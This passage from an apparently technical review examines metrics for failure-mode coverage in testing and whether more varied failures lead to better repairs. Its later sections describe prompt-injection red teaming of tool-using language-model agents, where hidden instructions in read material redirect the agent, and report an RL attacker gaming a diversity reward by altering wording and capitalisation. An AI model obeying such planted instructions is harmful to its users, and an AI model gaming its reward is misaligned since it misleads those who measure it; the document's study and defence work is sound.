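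Recall, an older measure, centres the neighbourhoods on the generated points, so one unrealistic point far from the rest gets a huge neighbourhood and seems to cover much of the reference set. Naeem and colleagues centred them on the reference set to avoid this. When they added distorted pictures to generated images of faces and bedrooms, recall rose by more than 11% and 15% respectively, while coverage rose by less than 2%. They also gradually shifted a ten-mode distribution towards one mode, and coverage fell steadily, but recall barely changed until that mode made up 90% of the samples.

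Even a perfect sample of the failure distribution doesn't score exactly 1. Coverage misses a reference failure only if its k nearest points, counting reference and found failures together, all come from the reference set. With two large sets of equal size, this happens with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the expected coverage is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.969 for the k = 5 that Delecki and colleagues used. If the search found r failures for every reference failure, the expected coverage is about 1 − 1/(1 + r)ᵏ. It therefore depends on the failure count, as the averaged dispersion score does:

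| Failures found by a perfect sampler | Expected coverage of 1,000 references, k = 5 |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 |

On the intersection problem, about 570 of the diffusion method's 1,000 samples were failures. If the metric counted only those failures, a perfect sample of that size would score about 0.89, so the reported 0.879 is little evidence that the method missed anything.

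### Rare modes and noisy disturbances

When the reference set comes from random search, each mode counts toward coverage in proportion to its probability. Missing a mode that makes up 1% of failures lowers coverage by only 0.01, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.043 between random seeds for the diffusion method on the lander. Rarer modes may be absent from the reference set, because random search can miss them too.

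A mode with only a few reference failures can also look covered when it isn't. If k is 5 and the mode has five reference failures or fewer, the fifth-nearest neighbour of each belongs to another mode. Each neighbourhood then extends as far as that other mode, so a search can find a failure inside it without finding the rare mode. A mode has to account for about 1% of failures to have a 95% chance of appearing at least six times among 1,000 references.

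High-dimensional noise causes a different error. In the pendulum example with a steady push, two noisy disturbances that cause a fall in the same direction are about 10 standard deviations apart, but the same push without noise is about 7.1 from each. With 500 references per direction and k = 5, the noise-free push lies in nearly every neighbourhood on its side. Two such pushes, one in each direction, would bring coverage close to 1, and each would have a density of about 100. This coverage score correctly shows that the search found both directions, but a tester could wrongly conclude from it that two failures are as varied as 1,000. Comparing behaviours instead of disturbances should help here too.

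Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran a series of simple checks on six diversity measures, including coverage. Coverage passed both checks in which modes disappear, one at a time or all together. But all six measures failed when two distributions differed completely in one dimension and were identical in many others, probably because a difference in one dimension out of many has little effect on ordinary distance. The measures could miss a failure mode that depends on one sensor out of many for the same reason. All six also failed at least part of a check in which one wide peak replaces two separate modes, much like a single normal distribution stretched over the two corners.

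Räisä and colleagues conclude that current measures can show which of several generators is better, but not whether a generator is good in absolute terms. They also found that data set size affects every measure, and that many are still affected at around 10,000 points. A coverage of 0.88 therefore doesn't mean that a search found 88% of what exists, and scores from reference sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

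Salvy and colleagues tried to make the score interpretable. Their version gives each neighbourhood credit for up to k found points instead of one:

(1/N) × Σ min(found points in the neighbourhood / k, 1).

They then rescale the result so that a set with 70% good samples and 30% useless ones, for example, scores 0.7. This makes the score more sensitive to wrong proportions, which helps when the aim is to sample the failure distribution, but it makes the score less useful to a tester who only wants to find each mode once. In the six-reference example, the hundred copies at 0.905 and the two different failures both score 0.5 before rescaling.

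### How many clusters were reached

Reference sets are expensive, so testers often group the failures they already have. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, did this when they introduced INDAGO, the tool that INDAGO-Nexus later extended. They pooled the failures from ten search methods and sorted them into K clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of K centres and adjusts the centres to fit. If pᵢ is the share of a method's failures that fall in cluster i, the two measures are

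cluster coverage = (clusters with at least one of the method's failures) / K

and

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K) / log₂ K.

(The printed entropy formula lacks the minus sign, presumably by mistake, since the stated range is 0 to 1.)

A search that finds one failure in each of four clusters scores 1 on both coverage and entropy. If it then finds 96 more failures in the first cluster, coverage stays at 1 but entropy drops to 0.12, although the search has lost none of its earlier failures. Entropy is highest when failures are spread evenly across clusters, so a sampler that correctly reproduces a very common mode also scores low.

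Both measures depend on the number of clusters, K. Suppose the pool contains failures at 0.10, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92, and one search found only the last three. With two clusters its coverage is 1/2, but with four it is 3/4, because the one mode it found is split into three clusters that each count as covered.

Biagiola and Tonella chose K by silhouette score, which compares items' distance to their own cluster with their distance to the nearest other cluster. They started at two clusters and accepted a larger number only if it improved the score by at least 20%. Even if all failures were of one kind, this procedure would split them into at least two clusters. It can also give a single failure high coverage. On the parking task, random search found about one failure per run and had an average input coverage of 55%. A method that tested the most promising of many random scenarios found 13 failures,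 but its coverage was 50% and its entropy zero, as they would be if all its failures fell in one of two clusters.

The choice of what to cluster matters even more. The next table compares two versions of INDAGO. In it, "inputs" means the starting situations or the shape of the track, and "behaviour" means the path the vehicle took.

| Task | Version | Failures | Entropy, inputs | Entropy, behaviour |
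| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | Hill climbing | 11 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Driving | Genetic algorithm | 42 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Parking | Hill climbing | 13 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Parking | Genetic algorithm | 27 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

On the driving task, the genetic algorithm found almost four times as many failures as hill climbing. The tracks where it found them were spread almost evenly over the clusters, but the car nearly always failed in a similar way. A tester who clustered only the tracks would have preferred the genetic algorithm for both the number of failures and their spread. Clustering behaviour has problems too. Biagiola and Tonella padded shorter paths with zeros to make all paths equally long, so two runs may be put in different clusters mainly because one failed sooner.

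A method's cluster coverage also depends on which other methods are in the pool, and a method evaluated alone always scores 100%. On the walking humanoid, INDAGO's hill-climbing version had an input coverage of 57% when the pool held failures from all ten methods, but 100% when it was compared with only the replayed failures from the humanoid's training.

Two methods can reach the same clusters and still find different failures within them. To check this, Biagiola and Tonella computed a purity coefficient for each cluster, the sum of the squares of the two methods' shares of its failures. It is 1 if every failure in the cluster came from the same method. They conclude that INDAGO's failures and the replayed ones are highly complementary, but this is doubtful for the hill-climbing version. On the parking task, the average purity of the input clusters was 0.60. Since there were 31 replayed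 failures and 13 new ones, even perfectly mixed clusters would have had a purity of 0.58.

### Whether clusters match causes

Counting clusters is most useful if each cluster has one cause. *CAFD* (2026), a paper on detecting faults in image-processing networks, estimates the number of faults with the clustering method of Aghababaeyan and colleagues. It describes images in one cluster as failing from the same root cause, but the retraining experiment by Aghababaeyan and colleagues didn't establish that. They chose the clustering settings partly by silhouette score and a similar measure, which favor compact, well-separated clusters, but such clusters don't necessarily have one cause each.

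A more direct test is to create failures with known causes and see whether clustering recovers those causes. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) reports such a test on six networks for cars, including ones that detect drowsiness or predict steering angles. The researchers took images that the networks had handled correctly and altered them until the networks failed, using nine kinds of alteration, such as blur, darkness, sunglasses or a hand in front of the face. They tried 99 combinations of image features and clustering algorithms, and measured purity, here the share of a cluster's images that have its most common injected cause.

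| Image features | Clustering algorithm | Median purity | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From a general image network, unchanged | Any | 80% | 50–96% |
| From an image-compressing network or from maps of influential pixels | Any | 65% | 50–70% |
| From a general network retrained on the task | Density-based | 40% | 25–80% |
| From a general network retrained on the task | k-means | 27% | 22–29% |

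The same failures can therefore form fairly reliable groups or nearly meaningless ones, depending on choices that a tester cannot directly check without knowing what caused the failures. For instance, clustering by maps of influential pixels may separate two blurred faces because one has a shadow on the mouth and the other on the eyes, although blur caused both errors.

Even 80% is probably optimistic for real failures, because many have subtler causes than blur and darkness, which visibly change an image and are easy to group by appearance. Purity also doesn't penalise splitting. If one cause is spread over ten clusters, all ten can be perfectly pure, and a tester would count ten faults instead of one. These results apply to images, so they don't show how well k-means worked on Biagiola and Tonella's tracks and paths.

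### Average distance between failures

The mean pairwise distance needs neither a reference set nor clusters. The tester computes the distance between every two failures and takes the average:

mean pairwise distance = (sum of the distances over all pairs) / (number of pairs).

If a search draws its failures independently from a fixed distribution, this measure has the same expected value for ten failures as for a thousand. That is an advantage over the grid score and nearest-neighbour coverage, which both rise with the number of failures.

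A high mean pairwise distance does not imply good coverage. Suppose a system fails everywhere between 0 and 1. If a search finds many failures, half at 0 and half at 1, their mean pairwise distance is about 0.5, because about half of the pairs are 1 apart and the rest are 0 apart. Failures spread evenly over the whole interval average only 1/3, so two tight groups score higher than full coverage. If the first search also finds a third group at 0.5, equal in size to the others, its score falls to about 0.44.

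Repeated failures usually lower the mean pairwise distance as well. If a search finds one failure at 0 and one at 1, the mean distance is 1. If it then finds 98 more failures at 1, the mean falls to 0.02, even though the search has still found both kinds. Attack diversity retention is a ratio of such averages, so an attacker that alternates between two very different attacks could score higher than one that uses a wide range of attacks.

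*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* describes its coverage measure as an average pairwise distance, but the printed formula is

C = (1/n) × (sum over all i and j of the squared distance between failures i and j),

where n is the number of failures. There are about n² terms in the sum, so dividing by n doesn't give an average. With half of the failures at 0 and half at 1, C is n/2, which is 5 for ten failures and 50 for a hundred. A search could raise its score just by finding more of the same. Squaring also strengthens the preference for extremes. Even with a correct average, the two tight groups would score three times as high as the evenly spread failures (1/2 against 1/6).

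The reported scores may come from a different calculation than the printed formula, but readers would need the code to be sure. In the experiment on driving recordings, the version with the fewest failures had the highest coverage, which fits a true average better than the printed formula.

Geometric diversity, which Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested on images, penalizes repeats more heavily. It represents each input as a feature vector and computes the squared volume that the vectors span. Two vectors of length 1 at a right angle score 1, and at 30 degrees they score 0.25. An exact copy reduces the whole set's score to zero, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. The set also can't have more inputs than features.

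Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that sets of images with higher geometric diversity revealed more faults. However, they counted faults by clustering images, and they computed both the clusters and the diversity score from the same image network's features. Part of the correlation may therefore arise simply because images spread widely in that feature space fall into more of its clusters.

### Comparing the measures

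| Measure | What it needs | Do repeats raise it? | Can it show that a mode is missing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged dispersion | A grid over a space with few dimensions | Exact copies don't; near-copies can slightly | No, since the system may be safe in the gaps |
| Nearest-neighbour coverage | A reference set | Exact copies don't; near-copies can slightly | Yes, if the reference set has more than k failures of that mode |
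| Nearest-neighbour density | A reference set | Yes, in crowded regions | No |
| Cluster coverage | Pooled failures and a clustering method | No, if the clusters stay the same | Only if another method found the mode |
| Cluster entropy | Pooled failures and a clustering method | Only repeats of rarer kinds | Not by itself, since an uneven spread also lowers it |
| Mean pairwise distance | A distance between failures | Only repeats of rarer kinds | No |
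| Geometric diversity | A feature vector for each failure | No, an exact copy makes it zero | No |

As with averaged dispersion, a fair comparison needs equal numbers of failures. Repeats affect these measures differently, so a report should also give the number of failures left after removing exact copies.

A table of how many failures each method found in each cluster is more informative than a coverage percentage. Readers can work out coverage and entropy from it and see when 50% means one cluster out of two. The tester should cluster both inputs and behaviour, list every method in the pool, and check whether the ranking of methods holds with half as many clusters and with twice as many.

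If there is a reference set, the report should state its size, its source and k. It should also give coverage separately for each known mode, so that readers can see when a rare mode is missing even if common ones are covered. Scoring a second, independent sample of reference failures, equal in number to the failures the search found, shows what score a perfect sampler would get.

Even a small reference set can reveal a large gap in coverage without any formula. Random search is slow, but if the tester who ran search A on the two-corner system uses it to collect ten failures, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is in the left corner, where search A found nothing.

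## Whether finding more failure modes leads to better repairs

If a tester finds the left corner of the two-corner system, engineers can make the system safer by adding a second safeguard. Repairs to neural networks are less direct. Engineers usually retrain the network on the failures a search found, which may also fix failures nobody found or leave some of the known ones unfixed. Finding a wider set of failures could therefore make the system safer or only improve its coverage score. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* predicts a safer system, because a repetitive attacker gives the defender a narrower range of failures to learn from, but its experiments did not include a more varied attacker for comparison.

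### More successful attacks, weaker defences

*PIPETTE* tests this on language-model agents, which use tools such as email on a user's behalf. An attacker can hide instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent fails if it follows them. To harden an agent, developers run a red-teaming search, save every attack that works, and train the agent on these attacks until it ignores them and finishes the user's task.

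The researchers compared two earlier search methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both use GRPO. They ran each method for 250 steps against two agents, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. They then hardened each agent on each set of attacks in two ways, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The first rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. The second trains it to act as it did when there was no attack.

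They tested the hardened agents on 40 task pairs from another benchmark, using three attack methods not used in training. Two of these methods adapt to the agent over up to 250 attempts per pair. Vulnerability in the table is the highest of the three methods' success rates.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen: training pairs with at least one successful attack | 33.39% | 68.75% |
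| Qwen: attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Qwen: vulnerability after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen: vulnerability after fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama: training pairs with at least one successful attack | 25.18% | 27.32% |
| Llama: attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 |
| Llama: vulnerability after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama: vulnerability after fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

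PISmith succeeded on twice as many of the Qwen training pairs and collected two-thirds more attacks, yet reinforcement learning on its attacks left the agent far more vulnerable. The more successful search gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, all except Qwen after fine-tuning.

Each task pair accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Three of the four gaps favour RL-Hammer, by eight, one and two pairs, and the fourth favours PISmith by one. Only the eight-pair gap is large, and if the results were independent, two equally vulnerable agents would differ by that much slightly less than one time in ten. These results are good evidence that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee a better repair, but weak evidence that it usually leads to a worse one.

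After reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Qwen completed 54.64% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.82% after training on PISmith's. Some of the RL-Hammer-trained agent's apparent safety may therefore come from doing less, which also makes an agent harder to misuse. This can't explain the Llama result, where training on PISmith's attacks left the agent both less capable and slightly more vulnerable.

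The repair method mattered even more than the choice of attacks. With the same PISmith attacks, Qwen's vulnerability was 47.5% after reinforcement learning and 12.5% after fine-tuning.

### Attacks that only look different

*PIPETTE* attributes PISmith's extra successes to using the same few strategies on more tasks. The two older methods, PISmith and RL-Hammer, both include some protection against repetition, but it applies to the text of attacks rather than their strategy. PISmith rewards randomness in the choice of words and reduces this reward once attacks succeed often enough. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding attacks that shared few words with other attacks or had distant embeddings, but reported that the attacker earned these rewards by changing capitalisation and wording or adding irrelevant text. Names and addresses from the task also make two uses of one strategy look different.

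In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) similarly found that prompts from some attackers were far apart on average in embedding space, but most fell into a few categories of harm.

To compare strategies instead of wording, the researchers behind *PIPETTE* adapted a measure called the Explainability Score:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and writes one or more short explanations of how it works, without the details of the task.
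2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector.
3. A program learns a dictionary of 32 component vectors, chosen so that a weighted sum of a few components comes close to each explanation.
4. For a new attack, the program finds the components that best reconstruct its explanation. A second language model then grades from 1 to 5 how completely they account for the attack.
5. The program rescales the grade to between 0 and 1 and averages it over the attack's explanations.

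If the columns of X are the explanations, the columns of D are the components and Γ holds the weights, step 3 minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α × (sum of the absolute values in Γ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, so that each explanation uses few components.

A score near 1 means known components explain the new attack, and a score near 0 means its strategy is unfamiliar. Every 25 training steps, the researchers built a dictionary from all the attacks a search had found so far and used it to score attacks from one of the unseen test methods. The score should rise if the search keeps finding strategies that those attacks also use. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, while PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the first two dictionaries.

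The score can fall while the collection grows. The researchers suggest that repeated strategies dominate the reconstruction error, which leaves a dictionary of fixed size with less capacity for rare ones. A falling score therefore doesn't mean that the search has lost strategies it had already found.

The score also doesn't measure the share of strategies covered. Under the grading instructions, an attack scores 2 out of 5, or 0.25 after rescaling, when the components account for between 30% and 75% of it, and it loses a point if a critical part is missing. An attack can therefore score zero even when the components account for 70% of it. Nobody has checked the grader against human judgements.

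*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure. A language model assigns each attack to one of 35 published strategies, and the effective number of strategies is 2 to the power of the entropy (in bits) of the resulting distribution. An attacker that uses four strategies equally often has an effective number of 4. If it uses one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each, the number is about 1.2. This measure is easier to interpret than the Explainability Score, but it misses strategies that aren't on the list.

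### Rewarding new strategies

The search that *PIPETTE* introduces gives each attack an extra reward for strategy coverage:

coverage reward = (1 if the attack succeeded, 0 if not) × (1 − Explainability Score).

The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, keeping the earlier entries and adding only attacks that scored below 0.5. If the dictionary were fixed, the attacker could repeat one unfamiliar attack indefinitely. Padmakumar and colleagues' diversity reward also had this weakness. If the dictionary held only recent attacks, the attacker could return to old ones.

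The new search's dictionaries scored about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. The search trains on a version of this score, so the performance of agents trained on its attacks is better evidence. These agents were the least vulnerable in all four settings, at 20.0% for Qwen and 10.0% for Llama after reinforcement learning, and 2.5% and 5.0% after fine-tuning. Their lower vulnerability didn't come from doing less, since after fine-tuning they completed 58.76% of ordinary tasks for Qwen and 29.90% for Llama, compared with at most 53.61% and 16.49% for agents trained on the older methods' attacks.

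Several other differences between the searches could have contributed. The new search collected 16% more attacks than PISmith on Qwen and 18% more on Llama. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result, because PISmith's larger set had not given a consistently better defence than RL-Hammer's. The new search also tried 12 task pairs per step and visited each training pair about five times on average, while the older methods tried four per step and averaged fewer than two visits. Its attacks may therefore cover more tasks as well as more strategies. This is a serious concern on Llama, where it succeeded on 41.07% of pairs and PISmith on 27.32%, but less so on Qwen, where the figures were 70.54% and 68.75%. The new attacker had also learned its output format from some known attacks before the search began, which may have given it a head start.

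The 40 test pairs are also unrepresentative, because the researchers picked them from pairs on which simpler attacks had already fooled the undefended Qwen agent. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that low strategy coverage is the only cause of the weaker defences. A direct test would draw two sets of attacks from one collection, equal in size and covering the same tasks, but one with few strategies and the other with many. It would then harden the same agent separately on each set.

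### Equal numbers of prompts

Other red-teaming studies come closer to such a test by holding the number of prompts fixed. Yun's team trained four language models to refuse 1,024 prompts from each of several searches, then attacked them with prompts from all the searches. The models resisted an average of 81% of attacks after training on prompts from REINFORCE, and 83% when the search also rewarded novelty, measured with embeddings. This gain is smaller than the variation between runs. Training on prompts from GFlowNet, an earlier method that samples prompts in proportion to their reward, raised the average to 91%.

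Yun and colleagues' search raised it to 99.7%. The search automates the repair-and-repeat cycle by regularly hardening the target against the attacks found so far and restarting the attacker. The variety of attacks rose for about five rounds and then levelled off.

Narrow attacks also seem less useful for repairing models other than the one they were written for. The small model that REINFORCE's prompts were written for resisted 88% of attacks after being hardened with them, compared with 49% after being hardened with prompts from an attacker that had seen only five examples. But when the researchers used the same two sets of prompts to harden nine other models, REINFORCE's gave weaker protection on six of them.

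*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports a similar experiment on one small model. Hardening the model on the most varied set of 1,024 prompts protected it best against attacks from other searches, while models hardened on the other sets remained vulnerable to prompts from the most varied set. REINFORCE had collapsed to almost identical prompts, so its 1,024 examples were little more than one example repeated. The experiment shows that complete collapse is harmful, but not how much variety is enough.

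*Stable-GFlowNet* shows that variety helps, but that counting clusters can be a misleading way to measure it. The researchers hardened a model on prompts from four searches and then attacked it again. They grouped each search's successful prompts by embedding similarity and counted the clusters.

| Source of training prompts | Success rate before hardening | Clusters | GFlowNet's success afterwards | Stable-GFlowNet's success afterwards |
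| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 0.03% | 0.8% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 19.9% | 56.3% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 | 64.1% | 83.2% |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 4.7% | 22.5% |

Stable-GFlowNet and GFlowNet had almost the same success rate, but Stable-GFlowNet found seven times as many clusters, and training on its prompts gave the better defence. Part of the difference in defence arises because each model is good at resisting the attacks it was trained on. Jailbreak-R1's attacks are a more neutral test. They succeeded 0.55% of the time against the model trained on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts and 2.96% against the one trained on GFlowNet's, so the more diverse prompts still gave the better defence, but by a smaller margin.

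Rainbow Teaming and Jailbreak-R1 also found more clusters than GFlowNet, but they gave much weaker defences. Only about 75 of Jailbreak-R1's 1,024 prompts worked, so the model had few real failures to learn from. Nearly 700 of Rainbow Teaming's prompts worked, but they all came from a fixed list of topics and styles, which may have left out much of what the other searches' attacks used. If so, the extra clusters would have been of little use in defending against those attacks.

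### Robots and image classifiers

*RADIUM* compares four methods of finding failures and repairing controllers in simulations of drones, cars, power grids and robot arms. Two of the methods sample varied failures, one with gradients and one without. The first is compared with a method that uses gradients to find the worst failure, and the second with one that searches using REINFORCE. All four methods had the same number of simulations for search and repair. *RADIUM* then tests each repaired controller on 1,000 random disturbances. On the tasks without cameras, both sampling methods led to fewer failures than their counterparts. However, they also sample their repairs by tempering, while their counterparts optimise theirs, so the gain may not come only from more varied failures.

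More failures of the same kind soon stop helping. *FailPatch* (2026) varied only the number of recorded failures used to correct a robot's policy. Using 30 failures per task raised the success rate by 9.25 percentage points over using none, and going from 30 to 50 changed it by at most two points.

Repeated failures in the training data can even make a repair worse. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) trained small networks to sort short lists and checked them on every legal input. Ordinary training left an average of 11 failures, but training that concentrated on known failures left about 34. The researchers suspected that repeated hard examples had displaced other examples from the training set. When they removed duplicates, the average fell to 15, but the repair was still unreliable, with no failures in one run and 68 in another.

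The best tests for finding faults may also differ from the best ones for repair. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) found that, for a classifier, the most surprising inputs exposed the most faults, but diverse inputs were better for retraining when the budget allowed many inputs.

When the amount of training data is fixed, more variety means fewer examples of each kind of case. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) trained a model to judge robots' progress on 10, 25 or 50 tasks. With the same amount of data, covering more tasks improved its predictions overall but could make them worse on the tasks that all the training sets shared.

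### When likelihood and severity matter more

Coverage counts every mode equally, but some repairs reduce risk more than others. Suppose a system has one failure mode with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and nine with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 each. A search that finds only the common mode has 10% coverage, but repairing that mode removes 99% of the failure probability. Repairing the other nine would remove less than 1%, even though a search that found them all would have 90% coverage.

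Some experiments support putting effort where failures are concentrated. When Gupta and colleagues retrained an indoor navigation policy on 40,000 extra samples from places where it tended to fail, such as near blank walls and thin objects, its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples spread evenly over the environment lowered it only to 34%. *RoboMD* (2024) got the best results by retraining a robot on the failures that its search rated most likely, though a large set of failure modes also helped. *RADIUM*'s results are consistent with this, because it favours disturbances that are both likely and severe, so they support seeking variety among failures that matter rather than novelty alone.

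Rare modes become more important once engineers have repaired the common ones. The *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting repair data for a robot's most frequent failures first. In the fourth round, the robot's average progress through its task rose only from 80.5% to 81.4%, but its success rate rose from 50% to 75%. The report attributes the increase in success rate to repairs of rare failures that had stopped the robot near the end of the task.

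Likelihood is also a poor guide when an attacker chooses the disturbance. An attacker can try new strategies after others fail, whereas gusts of wind occur regardless of whether a controller can handle them. The adaptive tests in *PIPETTE* reflect this, while *RADIUM*'s random tests measure how often a controller fails under ordinary disturbances. Variety is therefore more valuable in red teaming than in most tests of vehicles and robots.

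The severity of a failure still matters when an agent faces an attacker, but *PIPETTE* counts every successful attack equally. An agent that gives away its user's money in one test gets the same score as an agent that makes one trivial mistake.
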